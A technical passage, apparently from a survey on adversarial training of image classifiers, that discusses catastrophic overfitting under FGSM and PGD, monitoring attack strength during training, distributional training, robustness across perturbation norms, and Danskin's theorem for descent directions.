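In all these cases, it matters whether the attack keeps finding high loss while the network changes. For weights θ, let δ_train be the change that the training attack returns, and compare its loss with the true maximum:

$$q(\theta)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\mathrm{train}}),y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]}$$

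Training lowers the numerator of q, the loss on the attack's examples. This guarantees a lower worst-case loss only if q stays near 1. A high q at the start of training, or on a network someone else has already trained, is not enough, because training may reach weights where q is low. Extra attack steps help only if they keep q high at those weights.

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, suggest why training moves towards such weights. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, using a different pattern for each class. When the pattern's strength was close to ε, FGSM training collapsed at ε = 4/255 and 6/255, although it was stable at both values on the original images. The pattern alone was enough to classify images that hadn't been attacked, but not attacked ones, so a robust network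 had to combine it with the content of the image. They argue that combining the two made the loss more curved, and that this curvature made FGSM fail.

Curvature also rose steeply at first in PGD training on the same images, but then levelled off. Under FGSM it kept growing and ended about 100 times higher. PGD training thus creates the same pressure towards a curved loss, but its attack still finds harmful examples as the curvature grows, so training can limit the curvature.

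Training with a single-step attack can avoid this overfitting when only a few of the network's weights are trained. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took an image network that was already robust and trained it further on a new dataset with FGSM, a single-step attack. When they updated all the weights, training was stable at ε = 8/255 but the network began to overfit to the attack at 12/255. When they updated only the final classification layer, it did not overfit to the attack even at 32/255. They suggest that limiting the trainable weights keeps the network from reaching solutions that make FGSM training fail.

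### Checking the attack during training

In practice, a developer can replace the true maximum in q with the loss found by a stronger attack, then run the training attack and the stronger one on the same held-out images at regular intervals to see whether the gap between them grows. In Croce and Hein's experiment, the accuracies under SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD separated clearly around iteration 4,000, although the problem wasn't visible in the SLIDE accuracy alone.

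The second attack should be longer than the training attack, because a short one can give a misleading result, as PGD-3 did after the collapse in Pan's experiment. It should also work differently. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added their patterns to ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, FGSM training collapsed so badly that even PGD found no adversarial examples, although AutoAttack did. Croce and Hein tested a network with a defence known to produce misleading gradients. It kept 78.6% accuracy under FAB, which uses gradients, but only 20.2% under Square Attack, which doesn't.

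No single attack is best for every network. In *Sparse-PGD*, the gradient-based attack was stronger on networks trained for ℓ1 and ℓ2, while random search was stronger on those trained for ℓ∞ and ℓ0. A sensible check would therefore run a long gradient attack often and a gradient-free search occasionally.

The frequent part of this check needn't add much computation. Suppose a developer trains with PGD-10 on batches of 128 images and runs a 100-step attack on 256 held-out images every 200 batches. Each check requires 25,600 image gradients, compared with 281,600 for the training in between, so it adds about 9%. Checking only once per epoch takes less computation, but a network can lose most of its robustness well within an epoch.

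### Letting a signal set the number of steps

Some methods use a signal of this kind to decide how long the attack should be. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts replace PGD with a Frank-Wolfe attack, which averages its steps instead of adding them up:

$$\delta_{k+1}=(1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k+\gamma_k\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta_k),y)\big)$$

The weight γ_k is between 0 and 1. If the gradient signs stay the same throughout, the result is a corner of the ball, with Euclidean length ε√d. Each sign that flips makes it shorter. If m of the d signs flip between the first step and the second, a two-step attack has length

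$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}=\sqrt{1-\frac{4m}{d}\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

relative to the maximum, where γ is the weight of the second step. With γ = 1/2, this is 0.95 if 10% of the signs flip and 0.84 if 30% do. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found that more than 30% always flipped in collapsed networks, while in more robust ones it could be as few as 10%. The length fell as FGSM training collapsed, even though the two-step attack itself succeeded on only 16% of images. The attack was too weak to expose the collapse by causing errors, but its two gradients did so by disagreeing.

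Their method measures this length on the first few batches of each epoch. If the average is above a threshold, the method halves the number of attack steps for the rest of the epoch, and otherwise it adds two. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the better of two reported settings reached 45.09% accuracy under AutoAttack in 16.9 minutes, compared with 45.38% in 49.8 minutes for PGD-10. Plain PGD-2 reached 44.12% in 15.3 minutes, so most of the saving at this ε comes from using few steps rather than from adapting their number. Adapting helped more at 16/255, where the method reached 29.57% under PGD-50, compared with 24.76% for PGD-2 and 31.29% for PGD-10.

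Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also describe two earlier methods. Curriculum adversarial training, by Cai and colleagues, adds steps as accuracy under the current attack improves. Wang and colleagues choose the number of steps for each image by testing whether the attack has converged. The curriculum rule would probably also add steps after a collapse, because accuracy under the training attack jumps then, just as it rises with a real gain in robustness.

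*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) keeps a single step but changes its length for each image. In its experiments, longer steps made a collapse more likely, and training on images with large gradients collapsed first.

A gradient-based signal can miss a failure, as it would have in Pan's collapsed run, where the FGSM and PGD directions still agreed closely. Adding steps also fixes only some failures. It didn't help He and colleagues when each step was too long, and more of SLIDE's sparse steps might still miss the diffuse changes in the ℓ1 ball. In such cases the developer has to change how the attack searches.

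## Does training on PGD examples protect only against PGD?

PGD training with enough short steps usually avoids the sudden collapse, but the network might still learn to resist only the kind of example that PGD finds. Dong and colleagues argue that a network trained with a single attack can overfit to that attack's pattern.

In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb (2021) go further, arguing that iterative gradient attacks often push images in similar directions and that this lack of diversity causes label leaking and catastrophic overfitting in PGD training. Their claim is too strong, since Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared under iterative attacks, and PGD training seldom collapses when its steps are short.

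If the milder version of the claim is true, PGD's examples for one image should lie unusually close together, and a PGD-trained network should do much worse when a different attack searches the same perturbation set. The evidence on whether the examples lie that close together is mixed, and PGD-trained networks mostly don't do much worse under other attacks.

### How far apart PGD's examples are

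Dong and colleagues measured the diversity of adversarial examples on 100 test images, using a network with no adversarial training. For each image, they ran PGD from several random starts and also drew examples from a distribution they had fitted to attack the same network. The average Euclidean distance between two examples was 1.56 for PGD and 1.95 for the learned distribution.

To interpret these numbers, we need to know how large the ball is. A CIFAR image has d = 3,072 values, and Dong and colleagues set ε to 8/255, or about 0.031, on the CIFAR datasets. (On SVHN they used 4/255, but no two points in that smaller ball are more than 1.74 apart, so a distance of 1.95 must come from CIFAR.) If we pick two points uniformly at random in the ball, the squared difference in each value averages 2ε²/3. If we pick two random corners, each value is the same half the time and differs by 2ε otherwise,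 so the average is 2ε². The typical distances are therefore

$$\text{random points: }\varepsilon\sqrt{2d/3}\approx 1.42,\qquad \text{random corners: }\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}\approx 2.46$$

PGD's examples were thus slightly farther apart than random points in the ball. This agrees with the restart experiments of Mądry and colleagues, who found distances close to those between random points. The two groups reached opposite conclusions about the diversity of PGD's examples largely because they used different baselines.

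The comparison with random points probably overstates how varied PGD's examples are, though. PGD moves each value by the sign of a gradient, so many values probably end at −ε or ε. If all of them did, two examples would differ only where their signs differ, and a distance of 1.56 would mean different signs at about 618 of the 3,072 values, or 20%. Two examples with unrelated signs would differ at about half of the values. The same calculation gives 31% for the learned distribution. On this assumption, PGD's examples have much in common, and the angle between two of them is about 53°.

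Mądry and colleagues reported angles close to 90°, which doesn't fit that assumption. Two perpendicular perturbations of equal length are √2 times that length apart. If they are also as far apart as random points in the ball, each must be about as long as a random point, which is 1.00 for CIFAR at this ε. A corner has length 1.74, so the end points in that experiment probably weren't near the corners. A distance of 1.56 corresponds to a right angle if the perturbations have length 1.10, and to 53° if they have length 1.74, so one would need the lengths to tell how similar the PGD examples of Dong and colleagues were.

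Average distance is also a poor measure of how well a set of examples covers the ball. Uniform random points cover it evenly, yet they are closer together on average than samples from the learned distribution, because points near the edge tend to be farther apart. Dong and colleagues also plotted the examples in two dimensions, where the PGD examples formed a tight group and the learned ones were scattered. They chose the two axes by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most. A group that looks tight on those axes can still be spread out along the other 3,070 dimensions.

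Similar examples needn't be a fault. If the loss is linear across the ball, one corner has the highest loss, and every good search should end there. All runs would then produce the same example, and training on it would be exactly what the objective requires. Similarity is a problem only if the search misses other harmful changes and training on its examples doesn't protect against them. Testing for this requires attacking the trained network in other ways.

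### Training on a distribution of changes

Dong and colleagues proposed adversarial distributional training as a remedy. Where PGD training looks for one harmful change to each image, their method looks for a probability distribution p over changes, and trains the network on samples from it:

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{p_i}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big)$$

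Every p must stay within Δ. The entropy H(p) = −E[log p(δ)] is larger when p is more spread out, and λ sets the entropy's weight.

Without the entropy term, the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. An average of losses can't exceed the largest of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the single most harmful change. The term spreads some of that probability over other changes that are nearly as harmful.

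A short list of candidates shows the effect. Suppose the attacker can choose only among K changes with losses L₁ to L_K. The probabilities that maximise the average loss plus λ times the entropy are

$$p_k=\frac{e^{L_k/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{L_j/\lambda}}$$

If two changes have losses of 2.0 and 1.9, the one with the higher loss gets 52% of the probability when λ = 1, 73% when λ = 0.1 and more than 99.99% when λ = 0.01. A very large λ would make all changes about equally likely, including harmless ones, so the method would train mostly on random noise. Dong and colleagues used λ = 0.01, but their entropy covers thousands of continuous pixel changes, so their setting isn't directly comparable to this example. In their tests, increasing λ generally improved robustness up to a point and then reduced it.

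They needed a distribution that a computer could fit quickly. In their most direct version, the change to value j is

$$\delta_j=\varepsilon\tanh(\mu_j+\sigma_j r_j)$$

where r_j is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, which keeps the change within the limit. For every image, the attack adjusts the means μ and spreads σ in seven steps, averaging over five samples at each step. This makes training almost five times slower than PGD training. A cheaper version trains a second network, called a generator, to predict μ and σ from the image and some of its gradients. A third version has the generator turn the image and random noise straight into a perturbation. Both versions with generators trained nearly twice as fast as PGD.

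The two versions that use μ and σ add independent noise to each value, so much of the extra distance between samples could be pixel noise around a single attack pattern.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, in percent. The CW attack is PGD with a loss based on how far the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score. The feature attack perturbs an image to make the network's internal features for it resemble those for an image of another class, and it uses 200 such target images. The last column gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack, including two not shown in the table.

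| Trained with | Unmodified | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW | Feature attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.80 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 70.85 | 68.81 | 58.46 | 37.45 | 37.40 |
| PGD | 86.91 | 50.03 | 49.40 | 50.23 | 50.46 | 48.26 |
| Learned distribution | 86.89 | 52.18 | 51.69 | 52.49 | 52.38 | 50.56 |
| Learned distribution, generator | 87.82 | 51.95 | 51.26 | 51.75 | 52.04 | 50.04 |

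Feature scattering is an example of overfitting to a family of attacks. It trains on a single-step attack that drives a batch's features away from their original distribution. The resulting network's accuracy was about 71% under PGD-20 and half that under the feature attack, while the PGD-trained network scored about 50% under both.

With the learned distribution, the version without a generator gained 2.2 points under PGD-20, 2.3 under CW, 1.9 under the feature attack and 2.3 under all attacks together. If PGD training had overfitted to PGD, the gain should have been small under PGD and large under other attacks. The even gain suggests a network that is somewhat more robust in general. Dong and colleagues also conclude that PGD training, unlike FGSM training and feature scattering, doesn't have a problem generalising across attacks.

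When the learned distributions were used to attack the PGD-trained network, the strongest left 49.97% accuracy, compared with 50.03% for PGD-20, a difference of six images out of 10,000. If PGD training had left the network vulnerable to a large group of other changes, a more varied attack would have had a good chance of finding some of them. Both attacks follow gradients, so they could miss the same changes, but SPSA, which estimates the gradient from loss values alone, did no better, leaving 54.37% accuracy at its strongest setting.

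The gain from the learned distribution also shrinks against a better baseline. When Dong and colleagues used the early stopping and weight decay of Rice and colleagues, PGD training reached 54.20% accuracy under PGD-100, and the version without a generator reached 55.01%. The version that produces perturbations directly from noise reached 54.43%, only 0.23 points above PGD training.

When a generator produced the adversarial examples, training on a distribution of them for each image worked better than training on a single one. L2L, an earlier method that trains on one generated change per image, scored 47.14% under PGD-100, while the generator version of distributional training scored 51.26%. But L2L also scored below PGD training, and Dong and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published results, so this comparison is weak evidence about what PGD lacks.

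The gain may come from a smoother loss. Dong and colleagues estimated the largest curvature of the loss around 1,000 test images and found that it was lower after distributional training than after PGD training. Noise seems to smooth the loss in single-step training too, and in both cases the smoothing could help without exposing the network to any new kind of attack.

### Variety without strength

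Baytaş and Deb's method makes training examples without using the gradient. Their generator turns a random vector into a perturbation without taking the image as input. It learns to make the network's features for attacked images differ from those for the originals, as measured by optimal transport, the smallest total distance needed to move one set of features onto the other. The classifier learns to label the attacked images correctly and to keep this difference small.

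They compared this with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, taking some of the PGD figures from earlier work. The table gives accuracy in percent. AdvGAN is an attack that trains its own generator against the already trained network.

| Trained with | Unmodified | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW, 100 steps | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.25 | 47.33 | 45.91 | 45.29 | 46.54 | 84.98 |
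| Random-vector generator | 94.17 | 65.24 | 57.50 | 48.62 | 27.54 | 72.44 |

The generator-trained network looks far better than the PGD-trained one under PGD-10, but it loses 17 points when PGD takes 100 steps and another 21 when the loss also changes. The PGD-trained network changes by about two points across the same attacks. It also does better against AdvGAN, which neither network trained on.

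Generator training compared better with PGD training on the other datasets. Under the 100-step CW attack, its accuracy was 38.25% on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.87% for PGD training, and 46.33% on SVHN, compared with 41.60%. But its SVHN accuracy fell by 13 points between PGD-10 and PGD-100, so stronger attacks might reduce or reverse its lead.

On CIFAR-10, only the network trained on varied examples depended on a particular attack. Variety helps only if the examples are also hard, and the perturbations used to train this network were chosen without regard to the image. They could therefore differ greatly from one another and still miss the changes most harmful to that image.

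### Stronger attacks on the same perturbation set

Pan and Yao's more recent benchmark tests every method with the same series of attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, plain PGD training scored 48.35% under PGD-10, 46.74% under PGD-20, 46.31% under PGD-50, 44.33% under AutoAttack and 44.50% under CR, a separate strong attack.

About half of the four-point drop came from running PGD for longer, which can't be evidence of overfitting to PGD's pattern because the attack was still PGD. The other two points came from changing the search, and are a rough upper limit on how much the network depended on PGD specifically. They probably overstate that dependence, because AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of almost any network, and choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy slightly favours networks that do well under that attack.

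On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training lost the least accuracy between PGD-10 and AutoAttack of the 21 methods in the benchmark. PGD with weight averaging lost the second least, falling from 55.05% to 50.49%. The single-step methods SSAT and ELLE lost 14 and 18 points on average. If training on PGD caused the drop, it should have been larger for PGD than for methods that train on something else.

The drop in accuracy from PGD-10 to AutoAttack is larger on datasets with more classes. With plain PGD training, accuracy fell from 26.68% to 21.44% on CIFAR-100 and from 23.36% to 17.04% on Tiny-ImageNet, a loss of more than a quarter. More attack steps explain little of the Tiny-ImageNet drop, since accuracy under PGD-50 was still 22.78%. Training on PGD examples probably doesn't explain it either, because N-FGSM, which trains on single-step examples, lost about the same share on Tiny-ImageNet, falling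 from 25.52% to 18.79%. The more likely cause is that AutoAttack targets particular wrong classes, which PGD with the usual loss doesn't do.

Defences that do depend on weak attacks give very different results under AutoAttack. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255. The cross-entropy and targeted-loss columns show accuracy against AutoAttack's two versions of PGD.

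| Defence | Originally reported | Cross-entropy | Targeted loss | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral training | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 66.77 | 26.93 |

Changing the loss changed the measured accuracy by half a point for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, and by 27 to 40 points for the other three. All three were less robust than the PGD-trained network, though they had seemed much more robust. Another defence, with a reported accuracy of 31.4%, had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the targeted one. The feature attack of Dong and colleagues had already reduced the feature-scattering network's accuracy to 37.45%, within a point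 of AutoAttack's result, so two different strong attacks give nearly the same figure.

Adversarial examples made on other networks are a further test, because they don't use the target's gradients. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and tested two adversarially trained networks on the resulting examples. The PGD-trained network classified 86.0% of them correctly, close to its 87.3% on unmodified images, while the FGSM-trained network classified 56.5% correctly. On examples made with a second PGD-trained copy, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under a direct PGD attack with the same number of steps.

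The results on MNIST are a little less reassuring. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network to 88.56%, while AutoAttack's two versions of PGD each reduced it to 90.57%. The difference is only two points, but it suggests some gradient masking, which could matter more for perturbations outside the original ball.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

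Even a perfect inner search can't guarantee protection against changes outside Δ, such as a rotation or a change in another norm. A linear classifier makes this exact, because we can compute its worst-case changes without any search. Suppose each input has one strong feature with value y and 100 weak features with value 0.2y, where the label y is +1 or −1. The classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and every weak feature a weight of a. The smallest change that brings an input to the decision boundary is then

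$$\text{in }\ell_\infty:\ \frac{1+20a}{1+100a},\qquad \text{in }\ell_2:\ \frac{1+20a}{\sqrt{1+100a^2}}$$

| Weight on each weak feature | ℓ∞ change needed | ℓ2 change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 2.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 2.24 |

When a classifier is trained with a perfect inner search over the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.25, the attacker can reverse the sign of every weak feature, so training sets their weights to zero. The resulting classifier resists every change in the ball by a wide margin. But an ℓ2 change of length 1.5 makes it misclassify every input, while a classifier that uses the weak features withstands that change. More attack steps or restarts couldn't have helped because the inner search was already exact, so the developer would have to change the perturbation set Δ.

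A similar mismatch exists for images. An ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10 often has a budget of 0.5. If the attack spreads this budget evenly over the image, each value changes by about 2.3 brightness levels, well inside the usual ℓ∞ limit of eight. If it uses the whole budget on one value, that value changes by about 128 levels. Any change that uses the whole budget on fewer than 254 values exceeds the ℓ∞ limit on at least one of them. An ℓ2 attack can therefore return a change from inside or outside the training ball, and one should check which before attributing the failure to the choice of Δ. If the harmful change lies inside, the training attack missed it or the network failed to learn to resist it.

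*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) reports a contrasting case. Single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in an ℓ2 ball of radius 32/255 stayed stable, and the network remained robust to 50-step PGD in that ball, but it had limited robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Because the network withstood the longer attack, this weakness is unlikely to come from the training attack failing to find strong adversarial examples within the ℓ2 ball. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball at ε = 8/255 is about 14 times as far from the image as the edge of that ℓ2 ball, so training never came near most of the perturbations in the ℓ∞ test.

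They also trained with norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For a general ℓp ball, the longest possible perturbation has Euclidean length

$$\varepsilon\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}$$

With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR, this is 0.03 for p = 2, about 1.35 for p = 32 and 1.74 for ℓ∞. Lower values of p prevented catastrophic overfitting but gave less ℓ∞ robustness, while robustness to ℓ2 attacks hardly changed with p. How well robustness transfers between two norms can therefore depend on which one was used in training.

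Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ perturbations with ε = 0.3 and found that its accuracy remained quite good under ℓ2 attacks of length 4.5, which are large enough that they could confuse even people. This unusually good transfer may be partly due to overlap between the two sets of perturbations. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so an attacker who spreads a length of 4.5 evenly changes each pixel by only 0.16, which is within the 0.3 limit used in training.

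But an attacker can also concentrate the change in fewer pixels, and the network's structure suggests this should work. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters. Each multiplied the pixel values by a constant and set everything below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is 0.5, raising a black pixel by 0.3 has no effect, which is a very good defence in the training ball. Raising it by 0.6 does have an effect, and an ℓ2 budget of 4.5 is enough to raise 56 pixels that much.

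PGD would have trouble finding such a change. While a pixel is below the threshold, the gradient with respect to that pixel is zero, so it gives no indication that a larger change would matter. Mądry and colleagues tested ℓ2 robustness only with PGD. Their figure probably overstates the network's ℓ2 robustness, given the thresholds and the fact that Square Attack beat gradient attacks on the same network in ℓ∞. A test with a gradient-free ℓ2 attack would be more informative.

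The thresholds may also explain why the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, the value used in training, since many pixels could have begun to cross a threshold together. But some failure at large ε is unavoidable. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square. Failure there doesn't count as overfitting, because no classifier could recover the label.

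Adversarially trained networks resist random changes much more easily than worst-case ones, even beyond the training ball. *PRBench* (2025) measures probabilistic robustness, or how often a network's answer stays the same under random perturbations. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks scored over 99% inside the ball they had trained on, and stayed above 93% as the radius grew. The worst-case accuracy of such networks is often around 50%. A high score against random noise is therefore little evidence of robustness to an attacker who searches for the worst change, whether inside Δ or outside it.

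Training also usually leaves out natural distortions such as blur and altered brightness. *Generalist++* (2025) tests adversarially trained networks on distorted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that were not used in training, including at the highest of five severity levels. Its method, which combines what is learned from separate training tasks, consistently did better than the standard adversarial training methods. The choice of training method can therefore affect robustness outside Δ, even though the objective doesn't directly train for it.

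The obvious remedy is to train on several kinds of change at once. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that most defences get significantly worse outside the threat they were trained for, that new training losses such as TRADES improve this only marginally, and that training on several threats forces trade-offs between them. The linear example has the same trade-off. With a weight of 0.1 on the weak features, the classifier withstands both an ℓ∞ change of 0.25 and an ℓ2 change of 1.5, but the ℓ∞ change needed to break it falls from 1.00 to 0.27. A developer could instead train one network for each threat, but the amount of training computation would grow in proportion to the number of threats, and the developer would still have to list them in advance.

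## Does correcting one worst-case example lower the worst-case loss?

At each update, PGD training corrects the network on one adversarial example per image. Even if the inner attack always found a change to the image with the highest possible loss, several changes could share that loss, and an update that lowers the loss on one of them might raise it on another. Training could then fit individual examples without making the network more robust.

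### What Danskin's theorem says

For one image x with label y, the worst-case loss is a function of the weights:

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

Let Δ\*(θ) be the set of changes that reach this maximum. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives the rate at which φ changes when the weights start to move in a direction h:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)}\;h\cdot\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

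The theorem requires Δ to be closed and bounded, and the gradient of the loss in θ to be continuous in θ and δ. After a tiny change in θ, only the examples that were already tied for the highest loss can be the worst. Among those, the one whose loss rises fastest, or falls slowest, becomes the new worst case.

If only one change to the input maximizes the loss, the worst-case loss φ is differentiable, and its gradient equals the gradient of the loss at that change. A gradient step on that one example is then a gradient step on the worst-case loss.

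Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger corollary that if g is the nonzero gradient at any maximiser, moving the weights along −g lowers the worst-case loss φ. They apply the theorem to the direction +g, find that φ rises at a rate of at least ‖g‖², and conclude that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference holds for a smooth function, but φ has a kink wherever several changes tie for the highest loss, and at a kink a function can rise in both directions.

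*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary. Cevher, one of the co-authors, gives a very simple one in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The model has one weight θ, the attacker picks δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so according to the corollary, lowering θ should reduce the worst-case loss, but it raises |θ|.

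This disproves the corollary, but θ = 0 is already the best possible weight, so no other update would have done better. It is more worrying when a good update exists and training on a single example fails to find it.

### Two examples with the same loss

Take a model with two weights and an image with two adversarial examples, A and B, that have equal loss at the current weights. Suppose both losses are linear in the weights, with gradient (1, 2) for A and (1, −2) for B. The table shows how fast each loss changes as the weights move.

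| Direction of the update | Loss on A | Loss on B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2), correcting A | −5 | +3 | +3 |
| (−1, 2), correcting B | +3 | −5 | +3 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Correcting either example alone raises the worst-case loss, although another direction would lower the loss on both. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because the loss on the other example starts rising immediately. Latorre and colleagues say their own counterexample also holds at any learning rate.

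Correcting A raises the loss on B because the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, with a dot product of 1 − 4 = −3. If the dot product were positive, correcting A would also lower the loss on B, and the tie would be harmless.

### Combining the gradients

Latorre and colleagues proposed a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several adversarial examples per image. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe the steps:

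1. Run PGD from M different starting points for each image in the batch.
2. For each m from 1 to M, take the m-th example of every image and compute the average gradient g_m of the loss with respect to the weights.
3. Find the weighted average of g₁ to g_M that has the smallest length, using weights that are at least zero and sum to one.
4. Divide this vector by its length and move the network's weights in the opposite direction.

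The shortest average u satisfies u · g_m ≥ ‖u‖² for every m. If some g_m did not, shifting u slightly towards it would make u shorter. Moving along −u therefore lowers the loss on all M sets of examples. For A and B, the shortest average is (1, 0), so the method finds the good direction in the table. In the one-weight example, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 average to zero, which correctly indicates that no update can help.

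Averaging the losses equally, roughly as Dong and colleagues do in distributional training, doesn't guarantee this. If the gradient for A were (1, 4), the average gradient would be (1, 1), and moving against it would still raise the loss on B at rate 1. The shortest weighted average would again be (1, 0).

DDi's guarantee is narrower than it looks when the batch contains many images. With eight images and three examples of each, there are 6,561 ways to choose one example per image. Any of these could be the worst after the update, but DDi accounts for only three. It also needs more computation, since three PGD-10 attacks with their weight gradients take 33 gradients per batch instead of 11.

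Latorre and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, DDi increased robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. To match the theorem's assumptions, they used networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. Most image networks break those assumptions because they use ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and so have a kink, and batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using averages over the batch. With batch normalisation, changing one image can alter the loss on the others, so the worst-case loss no longer splits into a separate maximum for each image.

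Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training still did better than their method on networks with both ReLU and batch normalisation, and that current theory can't explain why. So the proof that PGD training can take harmful steps is sound, but the method built to avoid them doesn't improve the networks people usually train.

### Do ties matter in real training?

One reply is that exact ties are rare, because two smooth losses are normally equal only on a thin surface in the space of weights, and training is unlikely to land exactly on it. Theorists often assume that ties don't occur. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), for example, assumes that each image has a unique worst change, because the worst-case loss might otherwise have no gradient.

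But updates have a finite size, so near-ties can also raise the worst-case loss. Suppose the loss on B starts below the loss on A by a small gap c. An update of size η that corrects A raises the loss on B by 3η, so the worst-case loss rises whenever η is larger than c/3. Unlike with an exact tie, a small enough learning rate avoids the problem, but the required rate shrinks with the gap. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximisers, which are closer to what PGD finds.

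Near-ties seem to be common. In the restart experiments of Mądry and colleagues, PGD found many distant examples with almost the same loss, and Cevher shows a similar result. However, two examples with equal losses can still give similar weight gradients, so that correcting one corrects the other. One could test this by running PGD several times on each training image and comparing the weight gradients at the end points. Frequent negative dot products would support the worry, and mostly positive ones would largely remove it.

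There is indirect evidence that the gradients are mostly compatible, or that conflicts between them get resolved over time. In the restart experiments, PGD training lowered the loss at far more end points than it trained on, and Mądry and colleagues also saw the loss on PGD examples fall steadily during training. But these results reflect many updates, so some individual updates could still have been harmful.

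Another reply is that later updates can repair the damage. In the example with A and B, suppose both losses start at 2 and η is 0.1. Correcting A lowers its loss to 1.5 and raises the loss on B to 2.3. The attack should now return B, and correcting it brings both losses to 1.8. The worst-case loss therefore rises from 2 to 2.3 after the first update and falls to 1.8 after the second.

This repair depends on the attack finding B once B has become worse. If the attack kept returning A, the loss on B would rise at every update, and the network would overfit to the attack's examples. In practice, the same image comes back only in the next pass through the data, so the repair has to wait until then unless training on similar images corrects the problem sooner.

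Convex problems give this reply a firmer basis. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a form of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the weights. In that form, the gradient g at any maximiser is a subgradient, meaning that the line with slope g never rises above the worst-case loss. If θ\* is the best set of weights, it follows that

$$g\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)\;\ge\;\phi(\theta)-\phi(\theta^*)$$

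The right side is positive until training reaches the minimum, so a small enough step along −g brings the weights closer to θ\*, even if it temporarily raises the loss. Neural network losses aren't convex, so they have no such guarantee. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also treats the outer update as a subgradient step, and warns that this step can mislead training when the inner attack reaches a loss far below the true maximum.

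Even in simple linear models, the worst-case loss can stay high for many updates. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied logistic regression with an exact inner maximum and a constant learning rate. For any attack size and any number of updates, they constructed a dataset on which the worst-case loss rises infinitely often and is still well above its minimum after that many updates. In ordinary logistic regression, the loss eventually falls at every step.

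The mechanism is probably a near-tie between opposite changes to a feature. The worst change depends on the sign of the feature's weight, so when an update moves a small weight past zero, the opposite change becomes the worst one. Still, Feng and Paudice prove that on any dataset a linear classifier can separate under attack, the gap between the worst-case loss and its minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t updates. Later updates therefore repair the damage in this setting, but no single bound on how long that takes holds for every dataset.

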